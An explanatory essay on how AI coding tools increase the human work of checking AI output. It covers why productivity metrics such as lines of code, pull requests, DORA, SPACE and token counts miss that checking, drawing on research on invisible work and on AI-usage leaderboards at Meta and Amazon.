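# Productivity metrics and the human verification of AI output

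## How people check AI output, and how engineering work is measured

Human verification of AI output means people checking that what an AI system produces is correct and fit for use. They review the output before anyone relies on it, teach colleagues what to look for, and object when something seems wrong. Productivity metrics are the figures an organisation uses to judge how much its people get done. AI tools increase both the output that these metrics count and the output that people have to check.

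Some engineers think their companies undervalue the work of checking AI output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 others. One interviewee complained that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes, while the reviewing is "not factored into anything". A broader version of this complaint is that organisations that adopt AI undervalue human verification because their metrics do not record it, and so they lose it. Judging that claim requires knowing how engineers check code and how companies have tried to measure engineers.

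### From request to release

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, and many do not let one person change it alone. An engineer who wants a fault in a mail program fixed can describe it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps with little supervision, and work on something else. The agent's work comes back as a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. With Copilot, the AI assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, the agent opens the pull request itself, adds its changes and then requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025).

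GitHub treats an engineer who assigns a task to a coding agent much like the author of the resulting code. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub also does not count the approval of the engineer who assigned the task, so another reviewer has to approve the change before anyone can merge it.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The author picks the reviewer, or a tool picks one using a rule of thumb. The reviewer reads the changed lines and comments on specific ones. The author replies and revises the change, or tells an AI agent to, and the reviewer then accepts it, rejects it or waits for another round. Once the reviewer accepts the change, the author can merge it into the main code, and a later deployment releases it to users.

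A pull request's reviewer no longer has to be a person. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its AI review to very large pull requests and to those written by bots, including its own coding agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that lets administrators authorise the AI reviewer to approve pull requests. An approval used to mean that a person had at least clicked a button, but now it may not, depending on how an administrator has configured the repository.

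None of these steps guarantees that anyone will notice an error. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the reported problem but introduced a new fault affecting how everyone views mail nearly all the time. The team found the fault only after the change had gone in.

### Review, objection and mentoring

Review worked better for another interviewee, a developer who had noticed that AI systems tend to add code for needs that nobody has. When a pull request contains such code, the developer comments "do we mean to do that?" and the answer is often no. The code can work and still be a mistake, because somebody has to maintain it, and it takes a reader who knows what the team wants to recognize the mistake.

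Objecting goes further than asking a question, because the person says that a change should not go ahead. People object in planning meetings and chat threads as well as in reviews, but on a pull request a reviewer can formally block the merge until the author deals with the problem. One reviewer described blocking a pull request and then receiving a very similar one a month later, because the AI lacked the context of the first refusal, even if the author had learned from it.

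Mentoring is meant to prevent that second pull request by teaching colleagues what to look for, so that they catch the error next time or never make it. Clear examples are hard to find because the prevented error would have been in someone else's later change. For example, the engineer who traced the mail fault might show a newer colleague which screens depend on that piece of code. If the colleague rejects a similar fix from an agent months later, the log will record the rejected pull request but not the conversation that led to it.

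Written code review comments contain a little teaching. About a decade before coding agents, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft teams by hand for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. In 12 of them, the reviewer pointed the code's author to documentation or a website to learn how to handle the problem.

### What code review is for

Those 570 comments were one part of a study of why engineers review code. Bacchelli and Bird also watched 17 developers and testers at work, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 78% put finding defects among their top three reasons for reviewing. Just as many included improving the code by making it more readable and consistent or removing dead code. Fewer included spreading knowledge (38%) or shared ownership (about 27%), which means that more than one person can look after each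 part of the code.

Reviewers' comments did not match their stated aims. Only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% were about improving the code. This weakens the view that human review is the last line of defence against serious faults. If review caught few deep errors in 2012, a company that cuts back on it in 2026 may lose less protection against them than people fear.

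Review comments are poor evidence of how much reviewers learn, because a reviewer can learn a great deal from reading a change and write nothing. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning, unprompted, as a reason for review. The managers mentioned it too, but none put it first, which is a hint that the people who set the targets rank learning lower than reviewers do.

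The purposes also depend on one another. Programmers said that finding defects required the best understanding of a change. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. Reviewing is one way people get to know files. So if a company kept reviewers to find defects but let the learning lapse, they could be catching fewer defects some years later. This is an inference from the survey answers, as the study did not follow reviewers over time.

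*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than a decade of studies and describes review as central to quality assurance and a way to pass on knowledge, but also as demanding work that often delays other work. The purpose of review now affects the case for automating it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) points out that full automation would look inevitable if review existed only to find defects, but is a much less obvious choice if review is also how teams share knowledge and train junior engineers.

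### How companies have measured programmers

Managers have long wanted a number for programmers' output, and the obvious one was lines of code. Apple used it in the early 1980s. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text, recounts that Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, reported his output as minus 2,000 lines after he replaced about 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm.

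Later measures counted story points, closed tickets and pull requests. Story points are a team's own estimates of the size of its tasks, added up as it completes them, and teams can inflate the estimates. People can close bug tickets without fixing the bugs, or split one pull request into several trivial ones. These metrics also cover only part of the job. Third Bit cites a field study that tracked 20 developers for two weeks and found that coding took up about a quarter of the working day.

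DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, moved the measuring from the individual to the team and from the code to its delivery. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, traces it to a 2014 study that began with four measures:

- deployment frequency, or how often a team puts changes into use;
- lead time for changes, the time from committing code to running it in production;
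- mean time to recover after a failure;
- change fail rate, the percentage of deployments that cause failures.

From 2015 the programme grouped its four measures into throughput and stability, and found that the best performers did well at both. In 2023 it narrowed the recovery measure to failures caused by a deployment, and in 2024 it added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned bug fixes.

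These are better measures than lines of code, because shipping broken software makes some of them worse. But the hours a pull request spends waiting for a careful reviewer are included in lead time, where they look like delay. If the reviewer prevents a failure, the change fail rate improves slightly, but nothing connects that improvement to the reviewer.

Nicole Forsgren, who had co-created DORA, wanted a broader framework, and in February 2021 she and five co-authors published SPACE. The name stands for five dimensions of productivity: satisfaction and well-being, performance (what the work achieves), activity (counts of actions and outputs), communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Its central warning is that no single measure captures productivity. SPACE recommends that a team measure at least three of the dimensions and get at least one of its measures by asking people.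 It also recommends choosing measures that are in tension, so that a team can see, for example, whether reviewers' satisfaction fell as the number of merged pull requests rose.

Checking fits quite easily into this framework. A team can count its reviews, time them, rate how thoughtful they are and ask reviewers whether the load is fair. Few teams seem to do all this. The six authors met in 2026 to look back on the framework, and Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, a newsletter account by one of them, calls communication and collaboration perhaps the most neglected of the five dimensions and says most organisations have hardly any way to track it. That dimension includes mentoring and the quality of reviews.

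### The claim, link by link

Put in full, the claim about AI and checking is a chain of five statements:

1. Organisations do not record most of the work of checking.
2. They reward the output that they do record.
3. People therefore move effort from checking to output.
4. AI increases the volume of work that needs checking, which strains the checking that remains.
5. Errors pass, and the skill to catch them declines.

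People can find a chain like this persuasive even when one part is false, so it helps to state what evidence would support or weaken each part.

Software companies record a lot of checking. Microsoft's review tool, for example, kept every comment on a central server as early as 2012. The claim that checking goes unrecorded must therefore mean that these data don't reach the people who judge performance, or that they leave out what matters, such as the care a reviewer took or the advice someone gave over lunch. Dashboards and appraisal forms with no place for checking would support the claim, while evidence that a company credits reviewing and mentoring in its appraisals would count against it.

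Who gets promoted, and for what, shows which work is rewarded. One developer told Newman and colleagues of a need "to merge 3 PRs a week" and thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. This is only a lead, because it is one person's impression. Written criteria would be better evidence, and pay and promotion records would be better still. If strong reviewers advance as fast as prolific authors, this part of the claim is wrong.

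It is harder to show that rewards change how people spend their effort. The best test would compare teams before and after a company sets an output target, alongside similar teams without one, and see whether time spent on review and mentoring falls. A drop in reviewing after AI arrives would not be enough evidence, because many developers would happily review less whatever the company measures. Houck reports earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on it, at least twice that share of a 40-hour week.

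Strain from volume is the easiest part to observe. Its signs are more and larger pull requests per reviewer, longer waits, and fewer comments per changed line. If waiting times stayed flat and reviews stayed as careful, that would be evidence against strain, and this might happen if AI review absorbed the extra load. Waiting time alone is weak evidence because reviewers who approve without reading are very quick.

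This statement also differs from the three before it because it does not depend on them. A company with excellent metrics that paid people well to review could still give its reviewers more AI-written code than they could check. If volume turns out to explain most of the damage, then the case against productivity metrics is largely wrong, however badly review is going, and changing the metrics will not repair much.

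The last statement predicts both escaped errors and a decline in skill, and either could happen without the other. Escaped errors should show up within months as failed deployments, withdrawn changes and unplanned fixes, and they should cluster in the changes that got the least scrutiny. If failure rates hold steady while people review less, that would be evidence against the first prediction. A decline in skill would take years to appear. Detecting it would require giving reviewers code with planted errors and repeating the exercise later with comparable people.

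Nearly all the evidence comes from software because software teams produce it as part of their normal work. Each commit, pull request, comment, approval, merge and deployment carries a timestamp and a name. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google, drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. A lawyer who corrects a clause in a machine-drafted contract may leave no record of the change other than the corrected contract.

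The logs record when someone approved a change but not whether that person read it. To find that out, researchers have to ask developers, and the answers depend on which developers they ask. The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed, most of them recruited for their heavy review loads, said the same mistakes now recur more often across pull requests. In the broader survey, 24% agreed that this had become more common, while 32% said it had become less common.

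## Why checking goes unrecorded

A reviewer who studies a pull request for an hour can leave the same log entry as one who approves it unread. Long before coding agents existed, sociologists were studying work that leaves little trace, and much of what they found applies to people who check AI output.

### Invisible work

The term "invisible work" comes from Arlene Kaplan Daniels's *Invisible Work* (1987). She wrote that people ordinarily understand work as whatever they have to do to get paid, so they value unpaid activities such as housework and volunteering less, however much depends on them. People also think everyone should contribute to society by working, so those whose effort does not count as work seem to contribute less.

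"Invisible labour" originally meant unpaid work, which excludes salaried code reviewers. Scholars have since applied the term to many kinds of labour, and *Mechanisms of invisibility*, a review of that literature, reports that they disagree about what invisibility means and what produces it. Calling the checking of AI output "invisible" could therefore mean that nobody records it, that the records never reach a manager, or that managers know about it but reward something else. A better dashboard would help with only some of these problems.

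In *Making Work Visible*, Suchman (1995) examined how people describe other people's work and noted that even scholars of work know little about how workers do their jobs. She argued that work tends to go unnoticed at a distance because the further people are from a job, the simpler their picture of it. A colleague at the next desk may know that a review took all afternoon, while a director sees only another merged pull request. Suchman also observed that in many service jobs, the better someone does the work, the less the people who benefit from it notice it.

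Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, start from the premise that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and these depend on the setting. In one of their examples, the nuns of a convent pray for the sick at the request of people outside. A bedridden nun can still shorten the convent's waiting list of prayers, so the other nuns regard her as working. Elsewhere, people would think the old woman was resting. Similarly, an engineer who stares at a screen for an hour without typing appears to be working only to colleagues who have some indicator for that work.

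### Three ways for work to disappear

Star and Strauss described three forms of invisibility. The most extreme is treating a worker as a non-person, which they illustrated with domestic service. The sociologist Judith Rollins took jobs as a maid for her research, and one employer and her son talked in front of her as intimately as if the room were empty.

This fits code review badly, because reviewers are named, salaried colleagues who can stop a change. It fits better further down the supply chain, where technology companies present the work of low-paid "ghost workers" as the achievement of AI, a practice that *Invisible Labor* (Lange, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing. Engineers do face a mild version. *How gen AI affects the value of development work* (Storer, 2024) reports ten interviews that DORA, the delivery research programme, held with development professionals in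 September 2024. Developers who cared about recognition worried that AI would get the credit for work they had done with it. Recognition depends on being able to ascribe work to a person, and when a feature is described as built by AI, there is no obvious way to credit the person who corrected it.

Background work is closer to what happens in code review. Everyone in a hospital can see the nurses, but people take nursing so much for granted that they stop noticing it. Hospitals routinely threw away nursing records after a patient went home. A group of nurses in Iowa responded by cataloguing everything that nurses do, with scientific references, although such a catalogue also makes nurses easier to monitor. Code reviewers have the same problem, because on a team that reviews every change, a careful review looks like the process running normally. The developer who told Newman and colleagues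 that reviewing was "not factored into anything" was describing background work, since leaders knew that reviews happened but left them out of the estimate.

Work can also become invisible when managers allocate money and people using figures from the workplace, without ever seeing the work themselves. Star and Strauss cite research on cleaners in Finland, whose employers judged them by visible cleanliness and by how often they cleaned, although tenants increasingly worried about bacteria and air quality, which nobody can see. A count of merged pull requests is the equivalent in a software company. It goes up by one whether three people examined a change closely or nobody read it. An agent that opens twice as many pull requests can double the count without anyone doing more checking.

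Evidence that engineers feel unrecognised does not by itself show that productivity metrics are to blame. A small company with no metrics could still take its reviewers for granted, and scrapping the metrics at a large one would not make anybody notice the reviews.

*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998), the introduction to the journal issue in which Star and Strauss published, argues that reorganisations often eliminate invisible but valuable work because planners who do not know about it allot it no time or staff. Its example is Apple's corporate library. In September 1997, shortly before Apple closed the library to save money, its defenders showed it to a senior executive, who replied that the engineers should already know all this. The introduction attributes the closure only partly to invisibility, and one anecdote cannot establish how often such things happen. But it does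 describe how unrecorded work can be lost even without bad incentives, when planners don't know what they are leaving out.

### Glue work, and who does it

In earlier research on hospitals, Strauss and his colleagues described "articulation work", the effort of fitting tasks together and getting them back on course when something unexpected happens. Plans omit it because a plan describes how things should go. Suppose a coding agent writes a change that passes every test but relies on a service that another team is about to retire. Someone has to know about the retirement, find out the date, tell the agent to use the replacement, and warn a colleague whose code has the same problem. The final pull request contains the revised code but probably no record of this work.

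Software engineers often call this glue work, a term that one of them, Tanya Reilly, popularised in her 2019 talk *Being Glue*. Her examples include noticing that a colleague is stuck, helping new engineers settle in, reviewing design documents and spotting that two teams' plans will conflict. She describes an engineer who does so much of this work that her team depends on her, but who is not promoted because she has not written enough code. Reilly argued that companies expect glue work of senior engineers and treat it as leadership, but that it can be a career risk for a junior engineer. Her talk is advice drawn from experience, and she did not measure how common the problem is.

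In 2017 the economists Linda Babcock, Maria Recalde, Lise Vesterlund and Laurie Weingart published experiments on tasks that help a group but do little for the career of whoever does them. Participants were in anonymous groups of three, and any one of them could press a button within two minutes. Whoever pressed it earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. If nobody did, all three earned $1. Everyone therefore gained if the button was pressed, but gained more if someone else pressed it. In mixed groups women pressed it about 48% more often than men. The difference disappeared in single-sex groups, which suggests that people were acting on what they expected of each other, since a greater taste for helping among women would have shown up there too. In another version a fourth participant could ask one of the three to volunteer. Women received 44% more of these requests than men and agreed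 to 76% of them, while men agreed to 51%.

The task in these experiments was pressing a button, which is far simpler than reviewing an agent's code. The results make it plausible that unrewarded checking would fall on whoever colleagues expect to accept it, but a separate study is needed to determine whether women check more AI output than men do.

Lange and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on open-source projects, which anyone can read and contribute to, and counted everything other than writing code as invisible labour. They argue that a contributor's public record on GitHub consists mainly of code, while mentoring happens in chat rooms closed to outsiders. This goes too far for code review, because a pull request on a public project keeps the reviewers' comments where anyone can read them, even if potential employers may overlook them.

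Checking can also go undone for a reason that has little to do with records. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invisible work from discretionary work, which others may see and value but workers do not strictly have to do. Code review is often partly discretionary, because a repository can require an approval but how carefully the reviewer reads is largely up to the reviewer. In the paper's experiment, 11 teaching assistants in a university course could choose whether to write feedback on students' answers. After grading, they saw an AI-written draft for a random selection of the answers. The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points, although they did not make writing it any faster. In interviews, assistants said that a draft made it easier to begin. The course had not changed how it recorded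 or rewarded feedback, so making discretionary work easier to start can increase at least some of the work that people neglect.

### The error that never happened

When a reviewer stops a serious fault, there is no outage or complaint to point to afterwards, a further difficulty that most glue work doesn't have. The value of the catch is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

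An engineering manager describes one such catch in *AI productivity is burning out your best engineers* (July 2026), an article in LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. An AI system had generated an authentication flow, the code that establishes who a user is. The product was regulated and had to keep an audit log of who did what, and the new code would have left gaps in it. A mid-level engineer spent most of three days stopping the code. The manager later saw that she had zero points for that sprint, the short period for which a team plans its tasks.

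Teams generally award points for finishing planned items, and stopping this flow was presumably not on the plan. If the team had put "check the authentication flow" on its board at the start of the sprint, she would have had a planned item to finish. Her score of zero therefore reflects the team's choice about what to plan for. But the team could hardly have known in advance that this check would take three days when most take an hour.

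Valuing what she did is harder. Suppose *q* is the probability that the fault would otherwise have got through and caused harm, *L* is the loss if it had, and *c* is the time the check took. The expected net value of the catch is *qL* − *c*, with *L* also measured in working days. The company knows that *c* is about three days, but because she stopped the change, nobody will ever observe *q* or *L*. The manager thought the gaps could have triggered a formal review process. As an invented example, if the review would have taken 100 working days and had a one in ten chance of happening, she saved ten days on average by spending three. If a later test would almost certainly have found the gaps, leaving a one in a hundred chance of a review, she saved one day on average and the check was a poor use of her time, but the sprint board would look the same in both cases.

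That gives managers a legitimate reason to be wary when someone claims to have prevented a problem, since an overcautious engineer who blocks harmless changes can make the same claim. A repair after an outage is much easier to credit because everyone saw the outage.

What would have happened without review is easier to estimate across many changes than for a single one. A company could compare how often changes fail after thorough and light reviews, as long as it adjusted for reviewers looking harder at risky code. This would estimate the average value of review, which would help the company decide how much of it to pay for. But promotion committees evaluate individuals, and the comparison would not show which engineer had prevented which failure.

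The LeadDev case is one manager's account, written to promote the manager's own phrase for the problem, the "invisible validator". It names neither the company nor the engineer, and does not mention whether the zero affected her appraisal. The manager did find out what she had done, but only because someone went back to look. The manager also reports that three mid-level engineers resigned within about two months, all complaining in some form of pressure to fix things without credit. By this account, the work falls on mid-level staff because they know enough to spot the faults but are not senior enough to hand the job to someone else. That matches Reilly's warning, but three resignations from one team are not much to generalise from.

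People who do preventive work do not always record it, even when recording is easy. *Invisible Data Curation Practices* (Sporsem, Hatling and Mikalsen, 2021) studied janitors at three Norwegian organisations that manage buildings. Property managers wanted records of small repairs, such as tightening a leaking tap, to help them plan maintenance. The janitors rarely made any, and an app that let them just photograph the finished job did not help. One janitor said he forgot to take the picture because it had no importance. Both janitors and managers acknowledged that few people are interested in this work while everything is functioning. The researchers shadowed only four janitors, for four hours each, but the same seems likely to be true of reviewers. An engineer who has to log every fault they catch will probably stop unless they can see that someone uses the log.

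### How much effort moves into checking

Unrecorded checking matters because AI appears to give people more to check. *Balancing AI tensions*, an article by Baolin and Harvey published by DORA, analyzes 1,110 written survey answers by software engineers at Google. The survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked how AI tools had affected their work over the previous three months. The article concludes that the time engineers save on writing often goes to auditing what the AI wrote, and calls this a "verification tax". One engineer described spending less time writing code and more time "babysitting the AI". Engineers complained about the effort of verifying for all ten uses of AI in the analysis, from generating code to learning.

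Engineers also reported working faster in all ten. The article does not say how many complained about verification or how many hours it took them, so readers cannot subtract the time spent verifying from the time saved. The complaint was widespread across tasks, but the article covers one company, which has unusually good internal tools.

*The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey run from October 2025 to January 2026, has the same gap. It questioned 44 software practitioners at nine organisations, three quarters of whom used generative AI every day. Among all respondents, 86% said that it had improved their development process, and 55% estimated that it saved them at least four hours a week. But 64% said that it made up facts, and 36% said that it led to excessive rounds of revision that needed more review or control. One respondent described the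 change as "more defining & reviewing, less actual coding". The questionnaire did not measure workload directly, and the paper leaves open whether total workload rose or fell. These respondents may check much more than they used to and still finish earlier.

The largest figures come from Harness, which sells software delivery tools. The company commissioned a survey of 700 engineers and managers at large firms in five countries for its 2026 report, *AI Productivity Is Up. The Way We Measure It Is Falling Behind*. According to the report, 81% of engineering leaders said code review time had increased since they deployed AI. ITPro's news story about the survey, *AI might help speed up software development*, attributes the same 81% to developers. The difference matters because leaders would be estimating other people's time.

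Harness also reports that 31% of a developer's day goes to AI-related "invisible work that appears in no metric". That would be about 12 hours of a 40-hour week, more than the 6 to 10 hours that the median developer reported spending on all code review in the survey by Newman and colleagues. The Harness figure may be higher partly because it covers more than checking. ITPro, which describes it as an estimate by organisations, says it includes fixing bugs and switching between tools. Some of this work must appear in metrics, though, because Harness's survey also found that 38% of organisations track the review of AI-generated code, which Harness calls the largest source of invisible overhead.

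That 38% is more useful than the headline numbers. If it is roughly right, most large companies do not track the review of AI output as a separate activity, though a substantial minority do. Harness has an interest in the result, because it advises companies to measure more. Its report describes code review as "toil" and overhead attached to the real work, which is oddly unsympathetic to reviewers given that Harness wants their effort counted.

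### What the review log leaves out

Code review is far better documented than nursing or a janitor's repairs because it leaves timestamped comments and approvals. If the engineer in the LeadDev account made her case on the pull request, her objections and the rejected code are probably still there. If the managers who evaluate people don't see such records, better reporting could fix that, but some things were never recorded in the log.

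Code review records don't show how thoroughly a reviewer checked a change. The time between a request and its approval includes breaks, meetings and work on other people's code, so it doesn't measure time spent reading. The number of comments doesn't show how carefully someone read either, because ten comments may all be about variable names, and a reviewer who has worked through a sound change line by line may have nothing to add.

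An approval also does not show whether the reviewer could explain what the change does or where it might break. The LeadDev manager similarly says that the reasoning disappears when an engineer silently approves AI-generated code. This mattered less when engineers wrote the code themselves, because the team could usually ask the author if a fault appeared months later. When an agent wrote the code and the engineer who assigned the task only skimmed it, the reviewer may be the only person who ever understood the change, and the log does not distinguish that reviewer from one who did not understand it.

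The log records only some of the errors that checking prevents. When a reviewer points out a fault and the author changes the line, the log contains both the reviewer's comment and the correction. It does not show what the fault would have done in use, for the same reasons that the authentication case is so hard to value. It also omits every error that someone stopped before there was a pull request. For example, an engineer who asks an awkward question in a planning meeting can prevent a bad change from being started.

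AI widens this last gap. Code review begins when someone opens a pull request, but an engineer working with a coding agent does much of the checking earlier, by reading each attempt and sending back the ones that are wrong. The Google engineer who complained of babysitting was describing this stage. The tool may keep the rejected attempts, but a reviewer of the pull request normally sees only the final version.

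## What companies count and reward since adopting AI

AI has changed what older measures of engineers' work indicate, and since 2025 several large companies have also begun measuring how much their employees use AI.

### Five measures

Lines of code were always a rough measure of how much an engineer had built, and they were of some use only because writing them took effort. Gergely points out in *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter, that programmers could already inflate the count with boilerplate (stock code that does little) or with code they meant to throw away. Now an agent can write that code for them, turning a one-sentence request into a thousand lines.

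A large rise in code can still reflect a real rise in work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, all the economic models in Kwa (2026) suggest that coding agents more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disagree. Even on Kwa's estimate, eight times the code could mean little more than twice the research, because coding is only part of the job. It could mean less if AI-written code is wordier.

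The number of merged pull requests used to indicate how many of an engineer's changes colleagues had accepted. It can now include changes that AI both wrote and approved. Engineers could already inflate the number by splitting one change into several, and an agent can now do this for them.

One way to improve on counting pull requests is to weight them by size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing fraction of the days they worked, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. Weighting corrects for trivial pull requests, but an unnecessary feature that would take a person a week to build still counts as a week of work, and a reviewer who persuades the author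 to drop it lowers the total.

Cycle time is how long a change takes from the start of work to release, and DORA's lead time for changes is one version of it. Teams use it to find where work gets stuck. If a change takes three days to write and one day to review, its cycle time is four days. An agent that cuts the writing to half a day brings the total down to a day and a half, two thirds of which is review. The easiest way to shorten it further is then to approve the change without reading it. A team can also make its cycle time look shorter by starting the clock late, for example by letting an agent work for a day before anyone records the first commit.

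The share of code written by AI is a newer metric, meant to show how far a team has adopted the tools. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that the company's internal dashboards track it. When AI only suggested how to finish a line, a high share meant that an engineer accepted many suggestions. Once agents write nearly everything, the share approaches 100% for everyone and no longer distinguishes between engineers. People can raise it by giving an agent jobs they could do faster by hand. Checking an agent's work can lower it, because an engineer who replaces an agent's 200 lines with ten good ones of their own increases the proportion of human code.

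Tokens are the units of text that AI models process, each about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate. Of the five measures, only the token count tracks what a company uses rather than what it produces. A low count once suggested that someone hadn't tried the tools, but a high count is harder to interpret now that agents can run for hours unattended. It may come from an ambitious project or from an agent that someone forgot to stop.

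Token counts are easy to inflate. The Microsoft engineer admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, and having it prototype features that nobody intended to build. An engineer at Salesforce said a desktop widget there displayed a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. According to the engineer, some developers met the minimum by asking the tools for projects unrelated to their jobs, and many looked up what colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average. Gergely relies on individual engineers for these accounts, so they are good evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is. Token counts also leave out the work of reading a colleague's pull request without AI help, because it uses no tokens.

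### Usage and careers at Meta and Amazon

Ring, Amazon's home-security business, was an early example of a workplace that tied promotion to AI use. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Ring's head, Siminoff, had told employees seeking promotion to describe how they had used AI to improve efficiency or customers' experience, and to give examples of AI projects and their outcomes. A Ring spokesperson confirmed the policy, which did not apply to Amazon as a whole.

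On 13 November 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in performance reviews from 2026. The change would not affect reviews for 2025. HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025) paraphrased the new expectation as rewarding employees who score highly on AI usage, but the memo's phrase suggests results achieved with AI rather than AI usage. According to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025), the company wanted to reward people who used AI to achieve exceptional outcomes in their own work or to improve their team's performance.

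The following January, Meta overhauled its review system. Under the new system, it would review employees and pay bonuses twice a year. Fortune (2026) described the change as part of a wider move among technology companies towards judging people by concrete output. HR Grapevine's *'Impact-evidence'* (2026) reports that leaders at an all-company meeting that month linked ratings and incentives to evidence of AI-driven output.

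Meta had already made AI part of its appraisals when The Information, a technology news site, reported on 6 April 2026 that an employee had independently built a leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics. It drew on data for more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at the public price of one Claude model.

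The leaderboard went down two days after the story appeared. A notice on it said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. Gergely speculates that Meta had realised how much waste the leaderboard encouraged, but Meta did not say so. The Information reported that the company had a separate official token dashboard for software engineers.

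Amazon's ranking, Kirorank, had a similar history. Employees built it to promote Kiro, the company's AI development tool. Users could also earn internal badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). On 12 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) reports that several worried their managers were watching the counts anyway.

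Some of them had reason to worry. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. That pressure came from a manager, so it could easily continue after a company closes its public leaderboard.

Amazon closed Kirorank later that month. It said internally that the ranking had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but told the Financial Times that it had never been an official or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said that the ranking had started with "good intentions" but that inflated token use had cost Amazon money, and he asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI to write useful code. This is harder to fake than a token count, but it still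 credits people only for writing code, not for checking it.

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company on 13 July 2026 over layoffs, alleging that it had used AI systems to help choose whom to dismiss and had disproportionately chosen people who took medical, parental or family leave. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026), the alleged methods included token-usage dashboards, keystroke and activity data, and performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms. The plaintiffs argue that a person on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores.

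Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that Meta told the Associated Press the claims lacked merit and that people, not AI, had made the decisions. A company director told the court in a declaration that the criteria were job level, past performance ratings, tenure and several others, none of them AI use. A federal judge declined to pause the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration, but wrote that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits". Sellers (2026) notes in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the two sides' declarations conflicted sharply and that Meta's account had not yet been tested in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing. If the plaintiffs are right, token counts helped decide who kept a job. But their complaint is about leave, so it would provide little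 evidence of how Meta treated people who spent their time reviewing.

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo with a new guideline for its software engineers. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that Amazon would prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Because these are slow to appear and hard to isolate, the company has sometimes used token counts, AI adoption, code changes and reviews instead. Terkowitz calls such metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and complexity. Terkowitz describes it as "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, and writes that the engineer should explain why to a manager.

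Amazon is keeping the metrics anyway. The memo says that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that engineers may use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo advises managers to find out why the lightest users, at the 10th percentile, use so little AI, and whether the heaviest, at the 90th, deliver correspondingly more.

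This is sensible advice for managers, but it leaves engineers in an awkward position. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, observes that the memo does not say whether formal reviews or promotion decisions use the metrics. Engineers who read that a number is relevant to their careers will probably treat it as a target, whatever else the memo says. The claimed correlation also supports the metrics less than it seems to. The memo attributes it partly to people "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind", which is nearly circular because the value of output metrics is in question. Strong teams may also have adopted AI first. And by Goodhart's law, a correlation that Amazon observed while few people were gaming the numbers may not last once many do.

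### The case for simple measures

Managers who use crude counts can reasonably argue that people rarely change how they work without a push. Gil Luria, the brokerage analyst who told Roytburg that Amazon's token race didn't sound healthy, also thought that most people would not try something new without an incentive. A usage count is good enough for this purpose because it shows who has not tried the tools, and a manager can ask them why.

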